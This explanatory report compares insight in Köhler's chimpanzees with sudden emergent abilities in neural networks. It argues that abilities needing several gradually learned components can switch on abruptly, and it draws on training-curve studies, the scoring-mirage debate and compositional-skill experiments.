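# Sudden abilities that appear when gradually learned component skills are all in place

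## What a sudden ability is, in apes and in neural networks

A learner sometimes fails at a task for a long time, then abruptly begins to succeed almost every time. Psychologists have studied such changes in animals and people for more than a century, often calling them insight. Machine-learning researchers now study them in artificial neural networks, usually calling them emergence. One explanation for both is that the ability needs several parts, each learned gradually, and appears once the learner acquires the last part or the link between the parts. "Sudden onset" here means a rise from near failure to reliable success that is short compared with the learning before it.

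### Sultan and the box

*The Mentality of Apes* (Köhler, 1925) describes a case that psychologists still argue over. Wolfgang Köhler, who worked with chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife, was a founder of Gestalt psychology, a school particularly interested in how the perceived organisation of a scene can shift. In January 1914 he shut six young chimpanzees in a room with smooth walls. A banana hung out of reach from the roof in one corner, and a wooden box half a metre long stood about two and a half metres from it. All six jumped for the fruit and missed. A male called Sultan soon gave up jumping and paced restlessly. Then he stopped in front of the box, seized it, tipped it towards the banana, climbed on while it was still half a metre short, leapt, and tore the fruit down. This happened about five minutes after the banana was hung, and Sultan took only a few seconds to get from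 his pause at the box to his first bite. Until that pause, none of the animals had paid any attention to the box. The next day the box stood five metres away, and Sultan pulled it almost directly under the fruit before he jumped.

Köhler distinguished real solutions from lucky accidents by the form of the movement, which is easiest to see in his simpler tests with fences. A dog in a blind alley saw food on the far side of the railing, hesitated, turned right round and ran to it in one smooth curve. Hens in a similar position rushed back and forth along the wire, and some reached the food only because a zigzag happened to carry them near the way round. Köhler considered a solution genuine if it was a single continuous action, often with a sharply marked beginning such as a halt or a turn of the head, rather than a string of separate movements that happened to add up to the right route. His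 formal criterion of insight was that the solution comes complete and fits the layout of the whole scene. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984), citing Köhler and his fellow Gestalt psychologist Kurt Koffka, reduced the criteria to three: the solution is sudden, direct and continuous.

Those marks describe a single performance and do not establish that the animal has acquired a lasting ability. Köhler's record of a younger chimpanzee, Koko, shows this. Koko, who was about three, met the same kind of problem on his third day at the station. He jumped, tried to lasso the fruit with his rope, and, while looking at the fruit, gave the box a few feeble pushes that moved it ten centimetres. When Köhler added a piece of orange to the bait, Koko dragged the box some three metres in one movement, climbed up and took the fruit. A few minutes later, with the fruit in a new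 place, he dragged the box most of the way, stopped a quarter of a metre short, looked puzzled, and then knocked the box about in a rage. In the tests that followed he tried an old shoe and other substitutes for a stick, and attacked the box. He did not solve the problem again until nineteen days after the first success, but from then on he kept the solution. The definition of sudden onset requires reliable success, which Koko reached long after his abrupt first success.

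Little is known about what the chimpanzees had learned before they came to Tenerife. They had lived for several years in the forests of West Africa, and Köhler assumed that any chimpanzee past infancy had handled sticks. He thought the gap in the record was harmless because he estimated that a habit of using a footstool would take at least about fifty repetitions to form by accident, and a chimpanzee in a forest climbs to its fruit and doesn't need a stool. This is a fair argument against the idea that Sultan had rehearsed the whole act, but it doesn't rule out that he had learned the pieces separately, by pushing things around on some occasions and climbing on them on others. That possibility is worth taking seriously because Epstein and colleagues later trained pigeons on such pieces separately and saw a performance with the same three marks.

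### A flat curve and then a climb

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights or parameters. It turns an input, such as a stretch of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. The weights are set by training. A program feeds in examples, measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce this error, which is called the loss. Each adjustment is a training step, and a language model may go through more than a hundred thousand of them. Researchers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and anyone with a checkpoint can test the network as it was at that point.

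Most current language models are transformers. A transformer treats a text as a row of positions, one for each token (a word or piece of a word), and its attention heads carry information between positions. For each position, a head assigns weights to the earlier positions and passes on a weighted mixture of their contents. The weights determine what information reaches the later stages of the computation, so if the weights are wrong, even stages that work well receive the wrong information.

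A network's accuracy on a task sometimes stays flat for a long time during training and then climbs steeply. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied this in a very small transformer, with one layer and one attention head. The network received a row of sixteen numbers between 1 and 16. It had to copy the first number and then add each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum that reached it. For a row that begins 3, 5, 14, the correct answer begins 3, 8, 2. Accuracy stayed low through a long plateau and then rose sharply as the loss dropped. All-or-nothing scoring does not explain the jump, because Gopalani and Hu marked each of the sixteen answers separately and took the average.

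The network was learning during the plateau. It got the first number right early on, since that takes only copying, while the attention head slowly moved its weight to the numbers each answer depends on. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of weight on those numbers, which rose from near 0 to near 0.8 over training, more gradually than accuracy did. Between steps 50 and 150, this share rose noticeably while the loss barely moved.

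The correlation could have been a coincidence, so the researchers tested it by intervening in training. Multiplying the attention weight on the right positions by ten from the start made the network find the solution sooner, and cutting it to a half or a fifth delayed the solution. They also gave an untrained network the attention settings of a trained one and trained only the rest, and the plateau disappeared. A head start in the layer that processes attention's output did not have this effect. In this toy case, one slowly improving part determined when the whole network abruptly improved. Why attention is slow to learn such a simple pattern remains unexplained.

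The same pattern is harder to see in a large language model, because its overall loss averages over everything in its training text. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, point out that this loss falls smoothly even while particular skills appear suddenly. They therefore tested public checkpoints of nine models on 91 small tasks and dated each skill by the first checkpoint at which accuracy passed a fixed threshold. This method shows the order in which skills arrive but not how steeply accuracy rises, since both gradual and sudden improvements cross the threshold.

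### One network over time, or many networks in a row

Graphs of sudden abilities come in two forms that are easy to confuse. A training curve plots a single network's performance against training steps, so it shows how that network changes as it learns. A size comparison plots performance against the number of parameters, or some other measure of size, and each point is a different network that started from its own random weights. It doesn't show any one network changing, just as a photograph of several children lined up by height doesn't show any of them growing.

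The confusion matters because chance plays a large part in what a network learns. Training begins from random weights, which are determined by a number called the seed. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, observe that comparisons between network sizes usually plot one run at each size. They trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at many sizes. One task was to add 40-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to 35 digits. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that managed the longer sums and one that did not. On a similar counting task, performance improved either steadily or abruptly with size, depending on which seeds were plotted. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because the starting weights it produces in a small network have no meaningful relation to those in a larger one.

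The odds of success mostly changed gradually with size. If 40 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, the most common result switches from failure to success, even though the odds have risen only moderately. To check whether the two clusters were an artefact of marking answers right or wrong, Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, and found the clusters again. They also found one abrupt change with size. Below a minimum size no run could do the longer sums, and the successful cluster appeared suddenly at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer. But success became the usual outcome only at a much larger size. A sudden jump in performance between sizes may therefore mark a real limit of capacity, or only the size at which most runs happen to succeed.

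Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, connect the two kinds of graph. They used Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints from throughout training, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters with ten random seeds each. One test was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers, where the right next token is the one that came at the same point in the first repetition. Within a single run, the probability that the model gave to the right token stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds of the same size. Larger models made it earlier on average, and some of the smaller ones never made it. At both 160 and 410 million parameters, all ten runs had made it by the end of training. The training curves show that larger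 models are more likely to make the jump before training ends. Someone who looked only at the finished models would see an ability that small models often lack and large ones have, and might infer that it requires a minimum size.

Inside the models, the jump coincided with a change in attention. Baherwani and colleagues report that the repetition task needs both heads that attend to the previous token and heads that copy. They took the attention patterns of the sixteen most influential heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the missing performance. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what the task requires but did not yet route information correctly.

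This shows that several parts had to be in place together, but not that each was learned gradually, as the explanation also requires. The heads went from a nearly uniform spread of attention to a recognisable pattern within the same interval as the jump, and late in training the Pythia checkpoints are a thousand steps apart. A part could develop smoothly within such an interval and still seem to appear all at once. It could also really appear all at once, in which case its own suddenness would need explaining. When Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on an artificial task, they saw plateaus and sharp drops in loss even for single pieces of the solution.

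Both kinds of evidence appear below, labelled as training curves and size comparisons.

### Something new, or the last piece

When a whole ability appears suddenly, the learner may have grasped something new, or a set of components may have just become complete. A component is a skill, behaviour or circuit part that a larger ability needs and that a researcher can measure separately. (A circuit is a group of network parts that together carry out an identifiable computation.) In completion, the ability appears suddenly because the learner has gained a missing component or the link between existing ones. In restructuring, the learner replaces one representation of a problem with another in which the same elements have different roles.

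In one task that Liu and colleagues built, the model sees the word "run" and must answer "RUNNING". They designed the task to combine two component operations, forming the "-ing" form and putting a word in capitals, and each has a separate test. When a model fails the combined task, its results on the two tests at the same checkpoint show whether it lacks a component or only the ability to combine them.

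Sultan's case allows either reading. Perhaps he could already shift boxes and climb on them, and he combined the two acts for the first time that morning. Or perhaps he had seen the box only as a piece of furniture, and once he saw it as something to stand on, the action followed. The two readings may describe the same event, and whether they do is a question for theories of restructuring. We can't use the classic marks to tell which reading is right, because both lead us to expect a sudden, direct and continuous action.

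Calling the performance insight doesn't settle much either. Shupe (2024), in *The irreconcilability of insight*, argues that the word means different things in different fields. Researchers who study people usually mean a changed view of the problem, and they rely heavily on their subjects' reports, above all of the "aha" feeling. Researchers who study animals have no such reports. Most of them follow the ethologist William Thorpe, who defined insight as the sudden production of a new and useful response without trial and error, and their disputes are largely about whether ordinary associative learning could have produced the same behaviour. An animal can meet this definition without any evidence that it came to see the problem differently.

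To show completion, a researcher needs measurements of the components from before the onset. With a neural network, the researcher can make these measurements later if checkpoints were saved. This isn't possible for Sultan, because he might have learned the components in the years before Köhler hung up the banana, and nobody kept a record of those years.

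## Why a task that needs every component switches on late and fast

To predict a whole ability from measurements of its components, a researcher also needs a rule for how the components combine. Under a conjunctive rule, the whole succeeds only if every component succeeds, as in a relay race, where one dropped baton loses the race. Under an additive rule, each component improves the result by its own amount regardless of the others, as when a quiz team adds up its points from each round. Steady learning of the components produces a steady rise in the whole ability under the additive rule, but it can produce a long flat stretch and then a climb under the conjunctive rule.

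### What multiplication does to a smooth curve

Suppose a task needs k components, and each works on a fraction p of attempts, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^k. Under an additive rule with equal weights, the average score is p.

| Reliability of each component (also the additive score) | Success with 5 components | Success with 10 components |
|---|---|---|
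| 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

As each component's success rate p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, success on the ten-component task rises from one in a thousand to one in nine. The smaller step from 0.8 to 0.99 takes it to nine in ten. At any level, a 1 per cent relative gain in p multiplies success on a task with k components by 1.01^k, a relative gain of about k per cent. For ten components that is about a tenth, which is too little to notice when the success rate is one in a thousand but noticeable when it is one half. If p rises at an even pace from 0 to 1, success on the ten-component task climbs from 10 to 90 per cent while p moves from 0.79 to 0.99, which takes a fifth of the learning time. A single component takes four fifths of the time to make the same climb.

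The same arithmetic applies when the skill stays fixed and the task gets longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) show in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model that gets each step right with probability p can complete a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. For an even chance of success, that is 69 steps at p = 0.99 and 693 at p = 0.999, so a gain of less than 1 per cent in single-step accuracy lets the model complete a task ten times as long.

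Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) named this effect multiplicative emergence in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*. The multiplication here happens when the learner performs the task. Multiplication can also occur in the learning process, but that is a different mechanism.

### Components that a learner has or lacks

Some components may not come in degrees. If the learner either has a component or lacks it, the whole ability arrives with the last one. Let q be the chance that the learner picks up any given missing component in one step of training. After t steps it still lacks that component with probability (1 − q)^t, so it has all n components with probability (1 − (1 − q)^t)^n.

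If a task needs ten components and a learner has a chance q = 0.001 of picking up each missing one at each step, the average learner has half of them by step 693. An additive score would then be 0.5, but only about one learner in a thousand has all ten. The share with all ten passes 10 per cent near step 1,600 and 90 per cent near step 4,600.

The average wait for the full set grows with n, but its spread hardly does. When q is small, the waiting times are close to exponential, so a missing component is about equally likely to arrive at each step, however long the learner has already waited. With ten components missing, the next one takes 100 steps on average, because any of the ten can come next. With nine missing, the average is 111 steps, and so on down to the last component, which takes 1,000. The average total is 1,000 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 2,930 steps. As n increases, this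 sum grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of n.

The successive waits are independent, so their variances also add up, to 1,000² × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²). The sum in parentheses never exceeds π²/6, so the standard deviation of the onset time never exceeds about 1,283 steps. The standard deviation equals the mean onset time with one component, but is 42 per cent of the mean with ten and 25 per cent with a hundred. Onset therefore becomes sharper, relative to the mean onset time, as the number of components grows.

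This sharpening applies to the scatter in onset times between learners. Within a single learner, the ability appears as abruptly as the last component does, and the model assumes that this component appears abruptly. The sharpening requires components of roughly equal difficulty. If one component takes a hundred times as long to learn as the others, it alone determines the onset, and the scatter is again about as large as the wait.

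These two accounts can produce the same average curve, so only individual runs can distinguish them. If the reliability of every component rises smoothly as 1 − (1 − q)^t, the product of n of them follows the same curve as the share of learners who have collected n all-or-none components. Each learner improves smoothly in the first case but jumps at its own moment in the second. In a grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues, average accuracy rose from near 0 to 80 per cent once a tenth of the training sentences favoured a rule based on sentence structure. Individual runs at that mixture scored either 0 or between 80 and 100 per cent, depending on which of two rules the network had learned.

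### When failures come together

Components seldom fail completely independently. Even when they don't, the success rate of the whole task cannot exceed the reliability of the weakest component, and it cannot fall below the sum of the reliabilities minus (k − 1), where k is the number of components, or below zero if that sum is negative. Success reaches the upper limit when the components all fail on the same hard attempts, and the lower limit when their failures overlap as little as possible. With ten components at 0.9, the success rate can be anywhere from 0 to 90 per cent, and it is 35 per cent if failures are independent. At 0.99, the range narrows to between 90 and 99 per cent.

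So the steep curve in the table depends on how much the components' failures overlap. If they overlap completely, the task's success rate matches that of its weakest component and rises no faster. A missing component keeps the task's success rate low regardless of overlap, because the task cannot succeed more often than a component that nearly always fails.

Evidence is mixed on whether the success rate on a whole task equals the product of the accuracies on its steps. *On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) describes a language model that carried out tasks on a user interface. It got 64 to 71 per cent of single steps right and completed 21.3 per cent of five-step tasks and 7.6 per cent of six-step tasks. Multiplying the step accuracies gives 11 to 18 per cent for five steps and 7 to 13 per cent for six, which is fairly close to the measured rates.

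*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on software jobs made of up to 20 linked subtasks, and on each subtask alone. For jobs with two subtasks, multiplying the separate success rates gave the observed rate. For jobs with 20, it predicted 41.4 per cent, but the models achieved 74.4 per cent. One reason is that a model that coped with the early parts of a job tended to cope with the later ones too. The other is that the grading checked only the final result and the earlier steps it depended on, so the test did not strictly require every subtask to succeed.

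Reliability can also change during a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each and had them keep a running total as the words came up. Most models were nearly perfect on the first word, but within 15 turns even the best had less than a 50 per cent chance of having made no errors. Accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on, and fell further when the researchers inserted mistakes into the record of earlier turns. The product p^k is therefore best used as a baseline, and departures from it need to be explained.

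### Four patterns behind a sudden onset

A task that needs every component can switch on suddenly even though each component improves steadily. This happens when the task's success rate is the product of the components' success rates and that product rises steeply. No new component appears at the onset, and the component scores predict success on the whole task throughout. This differs from completion, where a missing component arrives.

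The last thing a learner acquires may be a component or the connection between components. If it is a component, the test for that component stays near zero until the onset and then rises along with performance on the whole task. If it is the connection, the learner does well on every component test but still fails the composite task, which can be done only by using the components together. When two components each work on 95 per cent of attempts, the lower limit for the whole is 90 per cent, however the failures are distributed. A learner that manages only 10 per cent must therefore lack something that the two tests did not measure, such as recognising that the task calls for both skills, or passing the result of one to the other. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of trouble in open-source models, which often struggled to recognise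 and assemble simple skills from examples in the prompt. Adding examples of the simple tasks could make the combined performance worse.

The remaining pattern, restructuring, is a change in how the learner represents the problem, so success rates alone cannot identify it. A researcher who designs the component tests around the old representation may find nothing missing and mistake restructuring for a late connection. Identifying restructuring requires evidence of how the learner represented the problem before and after the onset.

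### The scoring objection

The best-known argument that sudden abilities in language models are an illusion also relies on the conjunctive rule. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the suddenness often comes from the scoring.

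Schaeffer and colleagues treat tokens as the components. They argue that the probability p of producing the right token rises smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L tokens and is marked correct only when all of them are right, the score is about p^L, which stays nearly flat and then rises steeply. If the score is instead the number of wrong tokens, it is about L(1 − p), which falls smoothly. They acknowledge that tokens are not independent and that the product is an approximation.

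They tested this on four models from the GPT-3 family, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. On longer answers, accuracy jumped as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token corrections each needed, performance improved smoothly with size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance, so the flat stretch was partly due to tests too short to register rare successes. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92 per cent of the abilities an earlier survey had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

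Older results on three-digit addition show how multiplying the reliabilities of components can explain a late, fast rise in accuracy. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites figures of 1 per cent accuracy for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent for one with 13 billion, and 80 per cent for one with 175 billion. If a right answer requires three right digits, the implied reliability per digit is the cube root of accuracy, which gives 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93. Per tenfold increase in size, accuracy rose three times as fast from the second model to the third as from the first to the second, while reliability per digit rose more slowly. The acceleration therefore disappears when each digit is considered separately, although three models are few and carrying makes the digits depend on one another.

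A sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Partial credit measures how often the components work, but someone who needs the total needs every digit to be right. A jump in the rate of correct totals is therefore a real change in what the model can be used for, even if accuracy on each digit improved gradually.

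This reply has limits, because sometimes only the scoring rule requires every component to be right at once. Schaeffer and colleagues made an ability "emerge" in a network that reads handwritten digits by giving credit only when it read every digit in a set correctly, though the digits were otherwise unrelated. On multiple-choice questions, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes the most probable, so the jump comes from a threshold on a single quantity. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends rescoring with a continuous measure before anyone claims emergence, and in these cases that measures the same skill more finely.

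Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". The conjunctive rule is consistent with this, since a task that needs ten independent components, each working 80 per cent of the time, succeeds only 11 per cent of the time. Both sides can accept the formula, but they disagree about what a steep accuracy curve is evidence for. The curve is good evidence that the whole task has become feasible, but it does little to show that anything new has appeared inside the network.

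The objection therefore applies to the steep product but does not settle the other patterns. Schaeffer and colleagues say they do not deny that language models can have emergent abilities. Some jumps remain under continuous scoring, including those Baherwani and colleagues saw in the probability of a single token. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports tests of training checkpoints on two collections of exam questions. Performance began to improve only once the training loss fell below a certain value, whether the researchers counted correct answers or used either of two continuous measures of the model's probabilities. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all.

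### A Korean test that recorded the steps

Son, Ko and Choi (2025), in *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage*, built a benchmark that can test both the objection and the reply. They gave 20 language models 100 questions that require knowledge of Korean customs. Half ask for a date and take five steps, and the other half ask for a person's zodiac animal and take up to seven. In one of the date questions, someone says on Foundation Day in 1993 that their birthday was the day before yesterday, and the model must give the lunar date three days after that birthday. It has to work out the year, know that the holiday falls on 3 October, go back to 1 October, count forward to 4 October, and convert that to the lunar date, the 19th day of the eighth month.

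Son and colleagues plotted scores for 19 of the models against the computation used in training, so the plot compares models of different sizes from several companies. They report scores near zero below about 2 × 10²⁵ operations and a surge above that. The position of this threshold is doubtful, because their formula for computation, six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, gives only about 1.5 × 10²⁴ for Qwen2.5-14B, the model they place just after the jump. The flat stretch is also partly due to the length of the test, since a model that can solve 1 per cent of such date questions will score zero on a set of fifty about 60 per cent of the time.

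To find the source of the surge, Son and colleagues fitted straight lines to the weaker models' scores at each step and used them to predict the five strongest models' scores. The predictions held for every step except the last. The last zodiac step is a simple division by 12, which hardly counts as a new ability, so they concluded that errors had accumulated over the steps, an effect this report calls a steep product.

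Their step-by-step scores suggest that this is only part of the explanation. A language model judged each answer and identified the first wrong step, so the score for a step appears to be the share of answers still free of error at that point. Dividing each score by the one before it gives the success rate of that step alone. On the date questions, Qwen2.5-72B scored 100, 74, 50, 30 and 4 per cent on successive steps, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 100, 70, 54, 40 and 32. The two models are close until the last step, the conversion to the lunar calendar. Qwen succeeded at that step on 2 of the 15 answers it still had right, and DeepSeek on 16 of 20. If Qwen had kept losing answers at its earlier rate, about 20 per cent would have survived instead of 4.

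The last step looks like a late component. DeepSeek was right eight times as often as Qwen, and the last step alone accounts for a factor of six. General strength does not explain this. OpenAI's o1-mini came second on the zodiac questions with 44 per cent, yet it failed the last step on every date it had right up to that point. Models also differed sharply on the division by 12. Of the answers that were still correct before that step, EXAONE-3.5-32B, from the Korean company LG, kept 1 of 11, and GPT-4o kept all 16.

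These counts are small, and the judge did not always reliably identify where an answer first went wrong. In one printed example, a model misread the calendar at the start. The judge noted the mistake but logged the failure at a later step. Some failures attributed to the last step may therefore have started earlier.

Averaging the same scores over the five steps, as partial credit would have done, gives Qwen2.5-72B 52 per cent on the date questions and DeepSeek-V3 59 per cent. A reader could hardly tell from that gap that only one of the models can usually convert a date to the lunar calendar.

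## Whether language models gain a combined skill when they have its components

The Korean test compared finished models, so it could show that one model lacks a step that another has, but not when the other model learned it. Finding that out requires tracking the component skills and the combined skill throughout the training of a single network. Okawa and colleagues did this in 2023 with a network that generates images.

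### Small blue triangles

Their network was a diffusion model, a kind of image generator that learns to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Each picture contained one object, either a circle or a triangle, that was red or blue and large or small. A three-digit code specified which object to draw. The training set held four of the eight possible combinations, which were large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small red circles. Okawa and colleagues then had the network draw the other four. Three of these differ from the nearest training combination in one property, and small blue triangles differ in two.

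The network learned the combinations in order of their distance from the training data. It drew rough shapes and sizes by the fourth pass through the data, but was strongly biased towards red until the tenth. Around the twentieth pass it began to use blue in the combinations one property away, and around the fortieth it suddenly produced small blue triangles. The order was the same when the researchers added background colour as a fourth property. The order held only partly for photographs of celebrities. One combination missing from the training set improved before those in it, which Okawa and colleagues attributed to an imbalance between men and women in the photographs.

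The accuracy curve for small blue triangles fits the product rule perfectly only because the researchers defined accuracy as a product. They trained three classifiers to judge each picture's shape, colour and size, then multiplied the three probabilities. Testing the rule independently would require counting the pictures that were right in all three respects.

On the separate scores, shape and size were good early, while colour kept the product low until the end. The network could already draw blue objects, as its training set included large blue circles and it had drawn blue in new combinations about twenty passes earlier. It was late in using blue on small triangles, which is closer to a late connection than a late component.

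A network may not learn a property as a separate component, even if the experimenter treats it as one. In another run, Okawa and colleagues chose the training set so that one digit of the code was 1 only for small triangles. The network then drew small triangles for two codes that called for small circles. Further training on a different missing combination did not fix this, and when the researchers added the small circles to the training data, the network forgot things it had learned before.

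### The order in which language models acquire skills

Liu and colleagues ran the most comprehensive recent test on language models. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple and 38 combine simple operations. In one composite task, the model is given "hola" and must translate it into English and reverse the letters to produce "olleh". The models had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters and came from families trained on different text. The evidence consists of training curves, with about twenty checkpoints per model over at most the first trillion tokens.

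The models acquired the skills in much the same order. Copying came first, then changes of case, then word forms such as plurals, then translation, with multistep arithmetic near the end. Liu and colleagues compared the orders by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The mean correlation over 45 pairs of models was 0.81, and the lowest was 0.64.

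In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged no earlier than its components. The completion account requires this order, but the count overstates the support for it. "No earlier" includes ties, which are common when checkpoints are far apart. Most composites that involve reversing a word stayed near zero throughout, so they could not have emerged before their components. The order also doesn't help distinguish between versions of the account. If two steps each work 85 per cent of the time, the pair works about 72 per cent of the time, so the composite will pass a threshold of 80 per cent later than its components even if the model needs nothing beyond the component skills.

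The other 22 cases are inversions. The composite skill emerged before one of its components in 19 of them (weak inversions) and before both in 3 (strong inversions). These cases are hard to reconcile with the theory, because a skill that depends on a component can't work before that component does. Either the model can do the composite task without the component, or the component's test requires something that the composite task does not.

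All three strong inversions involve giving a first letter, and the simple test seems to require something different from the composites. In the simple version, the model is given a sentence, such as "the cat went up the tree", and must answer "t". In the composites, it must find the first letter of a single word. These may be separate skills for a model that reads text in tokens. Shortcuts probably contribute to some of the weak inversions. A model asked for the first letter of the Spanish for "hello" can skip the translation and still be right, since "hola" also begins with h. The inversions show that a component test can easily miss the component that the whole task uses, so they don't refute the conjunctive rule.

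### The composition bottleneck

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict each composite task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks. For every task, they averaged the model's internal activity over prompts it had answered correctly to get a list of numbers called a function vector. They then left out one composite task and estimated its curve from the remaining ones, giving the most weight to tasks with similar vectors.

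When the remaining tasks included other composites, the predictions missed the true accuracy by about 0.105 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the error rose in every model. The average increase was 0.135, which more than doubled the average error. They call this a composition bottleneck. The curves of composite tasks share something that the curves of simple tasks don't capture, so performance on the components does not fully determine performance on the composite.

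Leaving out the composite tasks mainly made the predicted height of the curves less accurate. The squared correlation between predicted and true curves, which ignores their height, fell only from 0.75 to 0.69 on average, and in two models it rose. Simple tasks therefore predicted fairly well when a composite skill would improve, but predicted its accuracy much less well. Some of the extra error may have arisen simply because the omitted composites were the tasks most like the one being predicted. A more direct test of the conjunctive rule would multiply the scores of each composite's components at every checkpoint and compare the product with the composite's score.

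Liu and colleagues put the gap between checkpoints at roughly 20 billion tokens, although twenty checkpoints spread evenly over a trillion tokens would be 50 billion apart. Either gap is too wide to show how abruptly each skill appeared, though the study can still show the order in which they did.

The shared order also depends on how learning a skill is defined. When Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score, the mean correlation between models dropped to about 0.5. They explain that a weak model can reach half of a poor best score early without being any good at the task. A fixed threshold avoids that problem, but it tends to place hard tasks late for every model, so some of the agreement may reflect difficulty rather than dependence between skills.

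### Both steps, but not the two together

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, used 18 two-step tasks to look for cases where fully trained models can do each step but not the combination. One task was to go from a book's title to the year its author was born, and another was to add 100 to a number and double the result. A model saw ten worked examples before answering a new item. They also tested each step separately on the same items. The compositionality gap is how often a model failed the combination on items where it got both steps right.

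The gap shrank with model size but remained large. Within the Llama 3 family, it fell from 72 per cent at 1 billion parameters to 39 per cent at 405 billion, with no improvement after 70 billion. The gap counts only items on which the model got both steps right, so chance errors in the components can hardly explain it, and a model that could always combine two such steps would have a gap of zero.

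Models that write out their reasoning before answering had smaller gaps. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 per cent, against 49 for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation that answers directly. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a gap of 31 per cent, against 41 for its model that answers directly. Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that the cause is hard to establish for a proprietary model. A plausible explanation is that a model answering directly must find the author and then the year in a single pass through its layers, although it has a whole pass for either step alone. Writing down the author's name first would let the model do the two steps separately.

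Khandelwal and Pavlick also checked whether successful models compute the intermediate result on the way to the answer. They used the logit lens, a method that translates a model's activity at each layer into the words it would be most likely to produce if it had to answer at that point. When Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters gave the Spanish for the opposite of a word, the English opposite showed up clearly in the middle layers, before the Spanish. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, there was no trace of the director. Most individual items either clearly showed the intermediate result or clearly lacked it, and its presence was only weakly related to accuracy (r² = 0.22).

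How the model represents the words predicted the route much better. In some tasks, roughly the same shift leads from the representation of any question word to that of its answer, and in those tasks the model tended to go straight to the answer. A second decoding method and an experiment that altered the model's activity directly gave similar results, which makes it less likely that the missing trace was present but the logit lens failed to detect it.

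This makes it harder to tell whether an ability appeared because its components were all in place, since a model that has learned to go straight from films to years doesn't need the director. If the model learned to do this suddenly during training, its knowledge of directors would not explain the timing, even if that knowledge came first.

### Teaching a model to combine what it knows

If the connection is a separate thing to learn, it should be possible to teach it separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. They wrote 25 small functions that alter a string of letters, such as one that removes repeated letters and another that puts marks around each letter. The functions had meaningless names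 like "func_16", so the model could not guess what they did.

In the first stage, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model learned to apply each function when given only its name. In the second, Yuan and colleagues trained one copy of this model on single functions and another on pairs in which the first function's output is the second's input. They did not include the definitions again for either copy. The test problems used functions left out of the second stage.

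After reinforcement learning on single functions, the model solved about 90 per cent of problems with one function, but less than 25 per cent of those with two and almost none with three. If combining functions required no further skill, it would have solved at least 80 per cent of the problems with two, so it lacked the skill of combining them.

Practice on pairs gave the model much of the ability to combine skills. It then solved 64 per cent of new pairs, and its score rose from about 5 to nearly 30 per cent on triples and from 1 to 15 per cent on chains of four, neither of which it had practised. Seeing pairs was not enough to produce these gains. Another copy of the model, trained on the same pairs by rejection fine-tuning (imitating the model's own correct solutions), solved only 15 per cent of new pairs and never more than 2.6 per cent of triples.

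The model's errors on triples also changed after it practised on pairs. Yuan and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the answers. Before the practice, more than half of the failures came from ignoring the combination altogether, and most of the rest came from misreading how the functions were nested. Afterwards, the trained model never ignored the combination, and its main error was applying a single function wrongly. Once it had learned to combine functions, its success again depended on how well it applied each one.

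The skill of combining also carried over to a different task, but only when the model already had that task's component skills. In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had the basic skills for the game solved 17 per cent of three-number problems. After practising on pairs of string functions, without any practice on Countdown, it solved 35 per cent. A model that had the same string practice but lacked the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

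### Why practice on the parts is not enough

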